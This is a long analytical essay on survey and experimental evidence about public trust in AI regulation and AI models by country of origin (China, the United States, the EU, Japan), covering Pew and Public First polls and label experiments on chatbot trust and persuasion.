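More people trusted their own country to regulate AI than trusted either the United States or China, which fits the own-country preference explanation. But IT-Online reports that this trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, where people were nearly twice as likely to trust the EU as their own country. A preference for domestic regulation, at least, seems to depend on whether people think their state is competent.

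### Why the rise from 27% to 43% is not a trend

Pew returned to the subject in September 2026 with a survey of 37 countries, presented in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). This time Pew asked about foreign regulators in only some of the countries. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the EU.

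News reports disagree about how many places answered the question. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gives the number as 12 countries and regions. Twelve of the places in Pew's spring 2026 survey had not taken part in its 25-country survey a year earlier: Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The five places that trusted China most are all on that list. The most likely explanation is that Pew asked the question in the places it had not surveyed in 2025. But that doesn't explain the figure of seven, because at least nine of the 12 are middle-income countries. The exact list of places behind the medians is therefore uncertain.

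The two sets of medians come from different groups of countries. Four of the seven, Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, are middle-income countries that were not in the 2025 survey. That survey mainly covered rich countries: ten in Europe, plus the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Israel.

Suppose that 20% of people in every rich country and 45% in every middle-income country trust China, and that nobody changes their mind. A survey of 16 rich and nine middle-income countries would give a median of 20%, and a later survey of only middle-income countries would give 45%. Trust in China would appear to have more than doubled.

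It is risky to read these results as a trend, because the EU figures would then mean that trust in the EU had fallen by 19 points in about a year, which is hard to believe. In the 2026 results, China is the most trusted of the three in some middle-income countries, although the median share who trust it there is still below half.

### How closely the two gaps agree

Data from a dozen places allow a comparison between general opinion of China and the United States and trust in each to regulate AI. The favourability gap in the table is the share of people who liked China in spring 2026 minus the share who liked the United States. The answers on regulation are from 2026 in the first five rows and from 2025 in the others.

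| Place | Favourability gap (points) | Whom people trusted to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | +75 | China more than the US or EU |
| Malaysia | +56 | China more than the US or EU |
| West Bank and East Jerusalem | +48 | China more than the US or EU |
| Sri Lanka | +30 | China more than the US or EU |
| Bangladesh | +30 | China more than the US or EU |
| Indonesia | +43 | Both China and the US |
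| South Africa | +17 | Both China and the US |
| Nigeria | +15 | Both China and the US |
| Kenya | +13 | Both China and the US |
| South Korea | −17 | The US, but not China |
| India | −22 | The US, but not China |
| Israel | −62 | The US, but not China |

The measures agree well where one power is far more popular than the other. Every place that trusted China most had a favourability gap of at least 30 points, and the three that trusted only the United States all liked it considerably more than China. If Pew did put the question to all 12 new places, Singapore and Thailand are exceptions, with gaps of 39 and 33 points even though they are not among the places that trusted China most.

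For countries in the middle of the range, the gap between opinions of China and the United States is a poor guide to trust in their regulation of AI, because it doesn't show how favorable those opinions are. Nigeria has a gap of +15, and Nigerians trusted both powers. France has a gap of +9, but in 2025 most French people distrusted China to regulate AI, and much of Europe distrusted the United States too. The share of Indonesians who liked the United States fell from 55% in 2023 to 29% in 2026, so fewer of them may trust it to regulate AI now than in 2025.

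The 2025 medians allow another rough comparison. Median favourability was 48% for the United States and 38% for China, and median trust in each to regulate AI was 37% and 27%. The United States led by ten points on both measures, and trust was 11 points lower than favourability for each country. The match is partly luck, since the favourability medians cover 20 countries and the trust medians cover 25, but it fits the idea that people who view a country unfavourably rarely trust it to regulate AI.

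Turkey allows a more precise estimate, because Pew published the answers there by opinion of each country. Among Turks who liked China, 55% trusted it to regulate AI, and among those who disliked it 21% did. For the United States the shares were 57% and 12%. Let f be the share of people who like a country, a the share of them who trust it, and b the share of everyone else who trust it. Total trust is then

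T = f × a + (1 − f) × b.

In 2026, 43% of Turks liked China and 13% liked the United States. If the 2025 shares still held, about 36% of Turks would trust China with AI and 18% would trust the United States. That 18-point gap is smaller than the 30-point gap in favourability, which suggests that opinion of a country carries over only partly to trust in its handling of AI. Almost half of the Turks who like China don't say they trust it with AI.

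### Young people trust China more, and the right trusts the United States more

In 19 of the 25 countries in the 2025 survey, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI. Spain had one of the widest gaps, where 54% of younger adults and 21% of older ones trusted China. Some of the difference comes from older people who said they weren't sure. Younger adults were also more likely to trust the United States in only ten countries, including Nigeria, where 82% of them did, compared with 65% of older adults.

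Young people in most countries also like China more in general than older people do, and some of them judge its government more kindly. In Britain, 30% of adults under 35 think China respects personal freedoms, compared with 13% of those aged 50 and over. A more relaxed attitude to technology does not seem to explain all of this, because The News International reports that younger adults in several countries, including Canada, France, India and Malaysia, are more worried than older people about AI taking jobs.

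Ideology makes the biggest difference to opinion of the United States. In 15 countries, people on the right were more likely than people on the left to trust the United States to regulate AI. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted it to do so, compared with 15% on the left, and in Spain the figures were 45% and 21%. Supporters of several right-wing populist parties in Europe, including Reform UK, Vox in Spain and the National Rally in France, were also more trusting than other voters. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their own country to regulate AI.

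Such large differences are unlikely to come from different knowledge of American AI rules. Many respondents were probably judging the Trump administration. The pattern is reversed for the EU, which Trump's European admirers tend to dislike. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 61% on the right. In Germany, 43% of Alternative for Germany supporters trusted it to do so, compared with 78% of other Germans.

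If political feeling influences the choice of AI, a national average may hide two groups moving in opposite directions. An Australian company with customers on both sides of politics could lose some by advertising an American model and others by advertising a Chinese one. But these questions were not about the models, so they don't show whether either group would leave.

### Does a better image raise trust in China as a regulator?

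Moira Fagan, an author of both Pew reports on AI, discussed the 2026 results with Euronews (*Fear of AI job loss outweighs AI job creation excitement, study finds*, 2026). According to The News International's summary of her remarks, favourable opinion of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year, and this probably contributed to trust in China to regulate AI.

Her view has some support. In all 25 countries surveyed in 2025, people who liked China were more likely to trust it on AI. The same was true of opinions of the United States in the other 24 countries. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to be an accident. Opinion of China has reached or approached record highs in Colombia, Malaysia, Peru and Sri Lanka, although it fell by 11 points in Thailand in 2026. Silver and colleagues find that many of the largest recent increases were in richer countries where China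 had been very unpopular, such as Canada, Australia and Sweden.

The size of the effect is more doubtful. In the Turkish example, moving 10% of people from disliking China to liking it would raise trust by 3.4 points, if they became as trusting as those who already liked it. Median favourability towards China rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026, which at the Turkish rate would add fewer than three points of trust, compared with the 16-point difference between 27% and 43%. Even if everyone who came to like China had also gone from distrusting its regulation to trusting it, the rise in favourability would explain only half of that difference. Most of the difference must have another source, and the obvious one is the change in the list of countries.

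People's opinions of a country's technology policy could also shape their opinion of the country. Someone who admires how firmly China controls its technology companies may come to like China for that reason. Or a third factor, such as age, may produce both opinions. Young Spaniards are more likely than older ones to like China and to trust it on AI, and this could be true even if neither opinion influenced the other. Enthusiasm for AI may also lead people to hold both opinions. To separate these possibilities, researchers would at least have to compare people of the same age, politics and attitude to AI, and preferably interview the same people more than once.

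Comparisons between countries are even weaker evidence. Pakistanis generally like China and trust it to regulate AI, while Japanese people generally do neither, but the two countries also differ in income, history, alliances and other respects. A correlation across countries doesn't even show that the people who like China are the ones who trust it to regulate AI. In principle, China's admirers and critics within each country could trust it equally, with both groups more trusting in poorer countries. Pew's results within countries rule out that extreme case, but income could still explain part of the pattern across countries.

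The freedoms question shows how badly a correlation across countries can mislead about change within one country. In Silver and colleagues' figures for 37 countries, favourability towards China and the belief that it respects freedoms correlate at about 0.78, and a country where China is ten points more popular typically scores about ten points higher on freedoms. In Canada, favourability rose by 30 points, but the share of people who think that China respects freedoms has risen by only six points since 2021, rather than the roughly 30 that the pattern across countries would suggest.

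Trust in China as a regulator may follow the same pattern in rich countries, and Spain would be a good test. Favourable opinion of China there rose from 37% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. If opinion carries over at the Turkish rate, Spanish trust in China to regulate AI should have risen by about six points over that year. But if Spaniards view China more favourably mainly because they view the United States less favourably, that trust may hardly have changed.

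## Whose AI models do people trust, and do they use models they distrust?

People's confidence in China's AI rules is only indirect evidence of whether they would trust a Chinese model such as DeepSeek. The Public First poll provides closer evidence, because Public First asked people whose models they trust and which chatbots they use. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the firm polled people in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, Britain, the United States, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. It had a little over 18,000 respondents, an average of about 1,200 per country. It did not poll in China, which affects some of the results more than others.

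### Who people think is ahead

In 11 of the 15 countries, more people put China ahead in AI than put the United States ahead. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself. China fell short of half in at least four of the 11, so The Next Web was wrong to call them all clear majorities. In the table below, the shares who put each country ahead come from Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*. The "Neither answer" column is what remains of 100%, and the last column counts only people who chose one of the two countries.

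| Country | China ahead | United States ahead | Neither answer | China's share among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 49% | 36% | 15% | 58% |
| Britain | 44% | 26% | 30% | 63% |
| Canada | 40% | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| France | 40% | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| United States | 24% | 51% | 25% | 32% |

Wilkins reports that the remaining 25% of Americans answered "don't know", so the people elsewhere who chose neither country were probably undecided too. In Mexico, Britain, Canada and France, China therefore had a plurality of all respondents but a majority only of those who chose a country. Dahlkamp, who reported the poll for Politico, used the word "majorities" only for Japan, India and Vietnam, where most people thought the United States was dominant. Germans were the least likely to put the United States ahead, at 23%.

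Japan, India and Vietnam all have territorial disputes with China, which suggests that hostility can affect even people's judgement of which country has the better technology. But Poles like the United States better than China, and more of them still put China ahead in AI than put the United States ahead.

Public First found much the same a few months earlier in a survey for Politico's *Poll* (2026). It surveyed 10,289 adults online between 6 and 9 February, at least 2,000 each in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. In the four allied countries, the most common view was that China was more likely to build the first superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Most Americans rated American technology above Chinese technology, including in AI.

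Pew Research Center found the opposite among 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June, with China ahead by 36% to 12%. The different answer options can't explain all of this difference. Unlike Public First, Pew let people call the two countries equal, and 18% did. Another 33% were unsure, compared with 25% in Public First's poll. If the 18% had all picked the United States, along with enough of the unsure to bring their share down to 25%, the American share would have been 38%, compared with 51% in Public First's poll. China's share would still have been 36%, compared with 24%.

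Public First probably didn't get a different result from Pew by reaching too many Republicans, men or chatbot users, since all three groups put China ahead in Pew's survey (Republicans by 30% to 17%, men by 31% to 18% and chatbot users by 36% to 16%). Timing is also a poor explanation, because Public First's American respondents favoured their own country in February and again in the poll that came out in June. The difference may instead come from the wording, or from some less visible difference between the two samples. If a change of wording can reverse the result, many Americans probably don't have a settled opinion.

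Thinking that China leads doesn't seem to stop Americans from using American models. In a 2025 survey by the University of South Carolina, 83% of Americans who used AI used ChatGPT, and the launch of DeepSeek had not significantly changed which assistants people used. If that share still held in June 2026, when 36% of American users considered China more advanced, at least 19% of users both held that view and used ChatGPT (36 + 83 − 100). Pew also found that Americans who use chatbots were exactly as likely as those who don't to put China ahead, though non-users were less likely to name the United States and more likely to be unsure.

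### Japan first, the United States second, China tenth

The order changed when Public First asked whose AI models people trust. Net trust was +22 for Japanese models, +16 for American ones and −8 for Chinese ones, which put China tenth (Chen, 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*).

The Next Web reports that 19% of people outside the United States distrusted American models. If net trust outside the United States was also about +16, then about 35% trusted American models and 46%, the largest group, neither trusted nor distrusted them. The −8 for China is harder to interpret, because opinion was sharply divided and The Next Web doesn't give the shares who trusted and distrusted Chinese models. Opinion could have been divided within each country or between countries. If Japanese respondents gave Chinese models −60 and Nigerians gave them +50, for example,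 the average would be −5, although neither public was close to neutral. A company deciding where to sell a Chinese model would need the national figures.

The choice of countries also affects the scores. People tended to trust their own country's models most, and Public First polled people in Japan and the United States but not in China. If the firm weighted all 15 countries equally and people in China would have given Chinese models a net trust of +70, including them would have raised China's score from −8 to about −3. If Americans gave their own models +50, excluding American respondents would have lowered the American score from +16 to about +14. Making both changes, which favours China, would still leave the United States about 17 points ahead. Omitting China therefore exaggerates the American lead, but the United States would probably still lead if China were included.

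Japan ranked first even though none of the best-known chatbots is Japanese, so few people outside Japan can have based their answer on using a Japanese model. They were probably thinking of Japan's reputation, perhaps for making reliable cars and electronics or for threatening nobody. This is good evidence that national image affects what people say about AI models. It is also evidence that such trust has limited influence on use, because if trust alone decided what people used, Japanese models would be among the most popular.

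Answers about American models are different because many respondents had used one. Someone in São Paulo who says she trusts American models may mean that ChatGPT has been helpful, that she likes the United States, or both. The three scores mix experience and reputation in different proportions, so the gap between Japan and the United States doesn't show that people would prefer a Japanese chatbot once they had tried it.

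General attitudes to AI also affect trust in particular countries. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, found that geopolitical competition and loyalty to one's own group shape whom people trust to govern AI. But people who considered AI good for society and supported international cooperation were more trusting of a wide range of actors, including rivals. If the same is true of models, a Chinese company will win trust more easily where people are enthusiastic about AI. In the Public First poll, GZERO Media reports, people who thought AI would improve society outnumbered those who thought the opposite by the widest margin in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Similarly, Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found that optimism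 outweighed concern across 37 countries but that worry was high in Western ones.

However, publics that are optimistic about AI do not always see China as ahead in it. Of the four most optimistic publics in the Public First poll, Nigeria and Brazil put China ahead, while Vietnam and India put the United States ahead.

The American score of +16 may already be out of date, because it would not reflect any distrust caused by the Trump administration's order blocking foreign nationals from Anthropic's most powerful models. The poll appeared on 15 June 2026, within days of the order, so Public First must have done most or all of its interviews before people abroad had heard about it.

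### Trust in models from one's own country

The Next Web reports that people trusted AI models from their own country most, ahead of Japanese and American ones. This is the most direct survey evidence that people prefer AI models from their own country. It fits Pew's finding that people in most countries trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trust the United States or China to do so.

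Its weakness is that most of the 15 countries have no widely used model of their own. A French respondent could be thinking of Mistral's assistant, but a Nigerian asked about Nigerian models is probably imagining one. An imagined model has no record of mistakes or data leaks, which gives it a slight advantage in a comparison with ChatGPT. The answers still show that people like the idea of a domestic model, but not how many would keep using it if it wrote worse than the foreign one.

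Unlike people in most countries, Americans have the leading models at home, so national pride could explain some of their use of ChatGPT. But many Americans don't share that pride. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The figure was 56% among adults aged 65 and over but only 26% among those under 30, so loyalty to the country is unlikely to be young adults' main reason for using American chatbots.

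Loyalty may matter more in China, where users' trust in a model is linked to their national identity. But Melbourne Asia Review notes that Chinese policy requires companies to store and process data generated in China within the country, so it is hard to distinguish a preference for domestic models from the effect of these rules.

People elsewhere may want domestic AI because they want to depend less on a foreign power, which is slightly different from trusting the domestic product. In Politico's February poll, people in Canada, Britain, France and Germany broadly supported distancing their country from the United States. Among Canadians, 48% said that reducing reliance on the United States was possible and that their government should do it. In Britain, 42% thought this sounded good in theory but doubted it could happen. The questions were about reliance in general, so they cover defence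 and trade as well as AI.

For Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion on AI policy, researchers held focus groups and surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,774 adults. They asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity in six policy areas, including digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology and data it depends on. People chose safety in all six. But they were choosing a policy for the country, and someone can want Britain to depend less on foreign technology and still use ChatGPT.

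Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up for their preference. More than three quarters of the people in the Public First poll thought it important to keep their data in their own country, but they weren't asked to give up a foreign chatbot to do so. For the same reason, surveys of the public are a poor guide to what companies will buy. A purchasing manager who personally prefers a domestic model must still explain to her employer why it costs more or makes more mistakes. Surveys of companies can address this only if respondents have to say what they would give up for the model they prefer. Surveys of officials and academics measure the opinions of an elite that may know far more about AI than the public does.

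### Most people who distrust American models use them anyway

In the Public First poll, most people who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If "most" means at least half and applies to the 19% of non-Americans who distrust American models, then roughly one in ten people outside the United States, or more, use American models despite distrusting them. That would be well over a thousand respondents.

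The Next Web doesn't show whether trust affects the use of American models, because it doesn't compare people who distrust them with people who don't. Suppose that 60% of the people who distrust American models use one of the three chatbots. If 62% of everyone else does too, trust hardly matters, but if 90% of everyone else does, people who distrust American models are a third less likely to use one.

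"Using" a model can also mean very different things. It covers someone who tried Gemini once on a new phone, someone who drafts legal contracts with Claude all day, and people whose employers chose the chatbot. Some people who say they distrust American models may not have ChatGPT in mind when they answer, because they don't think of it as American or because the question made them think of the US government.

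Others may distrust all AI. Dahlkamp reports that 39% of people in the United States expected AI to make society better in 2024, and 34% expected it to make society worse. By 2026 the figures were 31% and 40%. The Next Web reports that in the British results, net positivity about AI among people aged 18 to 24 fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. Someone who distrusts all AI will say that she distrusts American models, but we cannot infer from her use of ChatGPT how she would choose between American and Chinese models.

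People can also have mixed feelings about AI. In its fifth annual study of attitudes to AI, Ipsos (2026) found that almost as many people said AI made them nervous as said it excited them, and that these were often the same people. Some people also use AI without feeling that they understand it. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of people across the countries surveyed intentionally used AI regularly, while about half said they didn't feel they understood it or knew when and how it was in use.

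### The trust paradox

Researchers had noticed the gap between people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it before chatbots became part of daily life. Sarah Kreps, Julie George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "trust paradox"*, proposed that this willingness can exceed trust. They tested the idea by asking Americans about five uses of AI: armed drones, general surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation.

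The first of the study's two parts was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge products whose features the researchers vary at random to isolate the effect of each feature. Respondents gave their views on using the technology and on trusting it. Support for use exceeded trust, most clearly for police surveillance, which also had more support than the other four technologies.

In the second part, Kreps and colleagues ran another survey experiment to find out why people would support something they didn't trust. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. Four beliefs helped explain the support. People feared missing out, expected later versions to be more trustworthy, thought the benefits outweighed the risks, or believed the technology would save time and effort.

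The word "paradox" makes this sound stranger than it is. Suppose a woman thinks that a chatbot's answers are right 80% of the time, which she considers too low to call trustworthy. A right answer saves her 10 minutes and a wrong one costs her 20. On average she gains

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes

per question, so it makes sense for her to use it. Now suppose she is asking about her taxes, where a wrong answer would cost her 300 minutes of letters and phone calls. She would lose 52 minutes on average and should do the work herself. Her trust in the chatbot is the same in both cases, and what changes is the cost of a mistake. (The sum works less well for privacy, because sending personal data to the wrong company can do harm even if the answer is perfect.)

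Kreps and colleagues' study is now mainly of historical interest for understanding the choice of foreign models. It did not compare AI from different countries, and it measured support, whereas the Public First poll recorded what people said they use. Supporting police surveillance is also quite different from using a chatbot, because the police make the decision and somebody else may bear the risk. Still, the beliefs the study identified, especially the fear of falling behind colleagues who use the technology, are plausible reasons for a German who distrusts American companies to use ChatGPT at work.

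### Trust doesn't matter, or there is no trusted alternative

One reading of the Public First result is that the trust people express has little effect on which models they use. People may tell a pollster that they distrust American models because they dislike Trump or large technology companies, then use whatever works. This reading fits the University of South Carolina survey, in which the share of Americans with a negative view of AI's impact rose from 22% to 28% while use also rose. It also fits the finding that people trust Japanese models but hardly use them.

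But people often give distrust as a reason for not using a product. In the same survey, lack of trust was the top reason Americans gave for avoiding ChatGPT. Half of American adults had used ChatGPT or something similar for work or study, up from 43% in late 2024, so distrust had not prevented growth, though it may have slowed it. Some people who avoid a product because they don't need it may also say they distrust it, so these answers may overstate the effect of distrust.

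Distrust can also lead people to use AI less without giving it up. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in its British study deliberately limited their use, largely because of worries about privacy and security. A poll that only measures whether people use ChatGPT would count most of them as ordinary users. Someone who asks it for recipes but distrusts it too much to mention his health would look the same in the Public First results as someone who tells it everything. The worries in the British study were not specifically about American companies, so they are evidence that trust matters, but not that a model's nationality does.

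People who distrust American models may instead use them because they know of nothing they trust more. Awareness of other models is low in the United States. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults which AI tools they had heard of, and 90% had heard of ChatGPT, 83% of Google Gemini and 51% of Claude. DeepSeek was the only tool on the list from outside the United States. Although it had made headlines around the world, only 31% of adults had heard of it, and 39% of those under 30. Awareness could easily be different in Brazil or Indonesia.

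The 42% of people in Britain who liked the idea of depending less on the United States but doubted that it could happen seem to be in a similar position. A European who trusts neither American nor Chinese companies may also use ChatGPT only because she sees no good alternative, so her using it doesn't mean she would turn down a good European model.

This reading does not easily explain why someone who distrusts American models but trusts Chinese ones would use only ChatGPT. In most countries, people can switch to DeepSeek quickly and for free, so those who trust Chinese models and have heard of DeepSeek have an alternative they trust. They may stay with ChatGPT out of habit or because it does the job better. The number of such people depends on how much distrust of the two countries overlaps, which nobody can work out from the average scores.

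Comparing France with Brazil would help show whether trust affects which models people use, because France has its own AI company, Mistral. If trust doesn't matter, people in both countries who distrust American models should use ChatGPT as much as those who trust them. If trust matters when people have an alternative they trust, the difference in ChatGPT use between the two groups should be larger in France. The comparison would only work if Mistral's models were good enough for everyday tasks. Otherwise, people would keep using ChatGPT whatever they thought of the United States.

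The second reading is more plausible on present evidence, provided that "trusted" means trusted more than the rivals. Suppose a user in Warsaw rates her trust in American models at four out of ten and in Chinese models at two. She would tell a pollster that she distrusts both, but she may use ChatGPT because she distrusts it less. In that case, she chose between the two countries' models based on trust, even though she uses a model she distrusts. Asking people whether they trust American models can't detect this. A pollster would have to ask the same people to rate both countries' models, then compare the difference between the two ratings with what they use.

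## Does the label of origin by itself change people's judgement?

People who tell a pollster that they trust American models more than Chinese ones may be judging the two countries or their own experience of ChatGPT. American and Chinese models also differ in price, quality and fame, so a survey can't show what people would think of the same model if it came from somewhere else. Researchers can ask about familiarity and quality and adjust for the answers, but this accounts only for the differences they measure.

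Random assignment mostly solves this problem. A researcher gives everyone the same model but tells a randomly chosen half that it is American and the other half that it is Chinese. In a large sample, the two halves will be similar in age, politics, experience with AI and other traits, including ones nobody measured. If their average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the label caused the difference. Schooler's fruit juice test with Guatemalan students relied on the same idea.

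A label of origin can change people's judgement by changing what they assume about the product. A woman who hears that a chatbot is Chinese may trust it less because she assumes that it sends her conversations to Beijing, but she might distrust an American chatbot just as much if it did the same. A researcher can reduce this guesswork by telling her where each chatbot stores its data, what it costs and how accurate it is.

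### How a conjoint experiment isolates one feature

Conjoint experiments give respondents this kind of information. In an imaginary experiment in Brazil, a respondent called Ana has to choose between these two assistants.

| Feature | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's country | China | United States |
| Monthly price | Free | 50 reais |
| Correct answers in a test | 90% | 90% |
| Where it stores data | Brazil | United States |

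Ana picks A. We can learn almost nothing about her view of China from this one choice, because A is also free and keeps her data in Brazil. But a computer chose every entry in the table at random, and it does the same for Ana's next pair and for every pair shown to a thousand other people. Across all those pairs, the Chinese assistants are on average as cheap and as accurate as the American ones, and store data in Brazil equally often. So any difference in how often people pick them must come from the maker's country.

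If respondents pick 45% of the Chinese assistants they see and 55% of the American ones, the estimated effect of the Chinese label is −10 percentage points. Changing the maker's country from the United States to China would then lower an assistant's chance of being picked by ten points, averaged over all the prices, accuracy levels and storage locations in the experiment. Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect.

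The 45% figure includes pairs in which both assistants come from the same country. These make up about half of all pairs in this design, and one of the two must win whatever people think of China. In the pairs with one assistant from each country, the Chinese one would win 40% of the time. That could happen if everyone leaned slightly towards the American assistant, or if 20% of people always rejected the Chinese one while the other 80% ignored the country and split evenly. The effect therefore does not mean that 10% of Brazilians refuse Chinese AI. A company selling a Chinese model would much prefer the second situation, since most customers would have no objection to its origin.

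The size of origin's effect also depends on the other features in the experiment. If prices ran up to 500 reais, most choices would depend mainly on price and the effect of origin would shrink, even if nobody had changed their mind about China. Ana also doesn't actually pay the 50 reais or hand over any data, so her choice is still a form of stated willingness.

Researchers have already used a closely related method in several countries at once. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 in China chose between pairs of AI systems for medical, financial or educational decisions. The systems differed in how they met various ethical principles. The study did not test the effect of origin, but it could have done so in all four countries if the descriptions had also named the maker's country.

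### The efficiency–security dilemma

Using a rival country's best AI could make an economy more productive but also dependent on the rival. Zhang and Zu call this the efficiency–security dilemma in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a poster for a 2025 conference on international political economy. They consider the dilemma new because the United States competed with the Soviet Union over security and with Japan over trade, but has both a security rivalry and close economic ties with China. The better a rival's technology is, the more people have to gain and to fear from using it. They therefore predicted that people would be less welcoming to advanced foreign technology than to ordinary foreign technology.

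In Zhang and Zu's design, each respondent reads about one technology that is spreading quickly among consumers, either AI or electric cars. The description randomly varies whether the technology is the most advanced or only average, whether its owner is domestic or foreign, and whether a foreign owner is a friend or a competitor and a democracy or not. Respondents then say whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. Ana's conjoint study uses the same kind of random variation but has respondents choose between two descriptions instead of judging one. Zhang and Zu planned to survey 2,200 people in each of the United States and China, but their results come from a pilot with 199 Americans that varied only sophistication and origin.

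In the main estimate, foreign ownership lowered support for a technology by 0.58 points. This is about half the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of their spread), which was 1.10, and it is a large effect for a few words in a description. The average answers were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more encouragement.

| Technology | Domestic | Friendly country | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
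| Average sophistication | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Most advanced | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The lower scores for advanced foreign technology are what the dilemma predicts, but the pilot is too small to confirm it. Spread evenly over the six cells, 199 people make about 33 per cell. The standard error of a difference between two cells is then about

1.10 × √(2/33) ≈ 0.27,

so chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.3. Combining the two foreign columns helps, but not enough.

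The table and the statistical model also contradict each other on friends and competitors. Friendly countries are 0.3 points ahead of competitors in the table but 0.30 points behind in the model. Since only the direction differs, somebody probably swapped the two labels in one of the calculations. The table fits common sense better, but that can't settle which result is right, because the experiment was supposed to test the common-sense view. For now the pilot is decent evidence that Americans want their government to be less encouraging towards foreign technology, but it is no evidence about whether rivalry makes this worse. Even the penalty for foreign ownership falls to 0.39 points, with a standard error of 0.24, when Zhang and Zu allow the effects of friendship and democracy to depend on each other.

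The question about government policy also doesn't directly measure which chatbot people would choose. An American may want Washington to restrict Chinese AI because it threatens jobs or military secrets, but still use DeepSeek for recipes because that use threatens neither.

### A Chinese label lowers trust in a chatbot's intentions

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) test the label more cleanly in *The persuasive power of large language models*. In April 2026 they recruited American adults through an online panel, with quotas to match the population on age, sex and ethnicity, and kept 403 for the analysis. Some read about DiscoveryAI, a fictional new chatbot from an American company, while others read the same text about ZhengheAI, a fictional chatbot from a Chinese company. All participants later talked to GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI.

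Before the conversation, participants answered 11 questions about trust. Some measured what the researchers call functionality trust, the belief that the chatbot is competent, and others measured human-like trust, the belief that it is honest and cares about its users. The Chinese label made no difference to functionality trust but lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the American chatbot would have the higher human-like trust about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

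These Americans thought that a Chinese company could build a chatbot as good as an American one, but were slightly less sure that the company would have good intentions toward them. This matches polls in which people rate Chinese AI highly but trust it less, and here neither experience nor price can explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues also measured collective narcissism, an inflated and defensive pride in one's group. They expected people who scored high on it to mark the Chinese chatbot down more heavily, but these people did not. This counts against the idea that wounded national pride drives distrust of foreign AI, at least in the United States.

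The comparison can't separate liking for American products from dislike of China, because it included no chatbot from a third country such as France and none without a nationality. The text also praised both chatbots as at the forefront of their country's technology, and ZhengheAI had no history of bans or bad headlines, so the label "DeepSeek" might have reduced trust more.

After the conversation, Liu and colleagues dropped 40 people who failed a question about the chatbot's name or country. This left 181 people in the American chatbot group and 222 in the Chinese one, a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in 20. Perhaps people forgot an American origin more easily because they expected it. If so, the exclusions removed more inattentive people from the American group, making the two groups less comparable. Any resulting bias is probably slight, but it could still matter because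 an effect of 0.26 is also small.

### The label made little difference to persuasion

The experiment mainly tested whether people resist arguments from a rival country's AI. Participants discussed one of two statements, "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or "Social Media Makes People Stupid". They first rated their agreement from 0 to 100, with no neutral option. The chatbot then argued for the other side over three rounds. On average, agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8.

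The rise did not differ reliably between the labels or between the topics. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the difference was small enough to ignore, with 0.28 standard deviations as the limit, and concluded that it was. But that limit is roughly five points on the scale, and the whole shift was only about ten. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the label, but the Chinese label could still have reduced the chatbot's influence by a fifth or even a third.

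The transcripts make a hidden effect of the label less likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated each of the participants' 1,209 messages without being told which chatbot the person had been talking to. Participants' stated positions moved towards the chatbot's side at the same pace under both labels, and the number of points they conceded roughly tripled after the first round in both groups. Only ten messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, four of them about the American one. Unlike the label, the topic affected how people argued, and their positions moved more slowly on surveillance than on social media.

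Liu and colleagues contrast this with recent work in which believing a chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive. They suggest that Americans may feel less hostile to China, which is far away, than to the opposing political party. Their choice of topics may also matter, since neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones, as a conversation about Taiwan or tariffs would.

Different types of trust may have different effects. Among people who discussed surveillance with the supposedly Chinese chatbot, those who thought it competent moved further towards its position, and those who thought it honest and caring moved less. Liu and colleagues propose that people who treat a foreign chatbot as a tool weigh its arguments on their merits, while people who treat it as somebody with intentions start to wonder whose side it is on, and may take a sincere Chinese chatbot to be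 loyal to China. But the pattern may be due to chance. The researchers found it in one of four groups of about a hundred people, after their planned explanation had failed, and they call it tentative. The two kinds of trust also tend to rise and fall together, and statistical models often give such closely related measures opposite signs even when their real effects aren't opposite.

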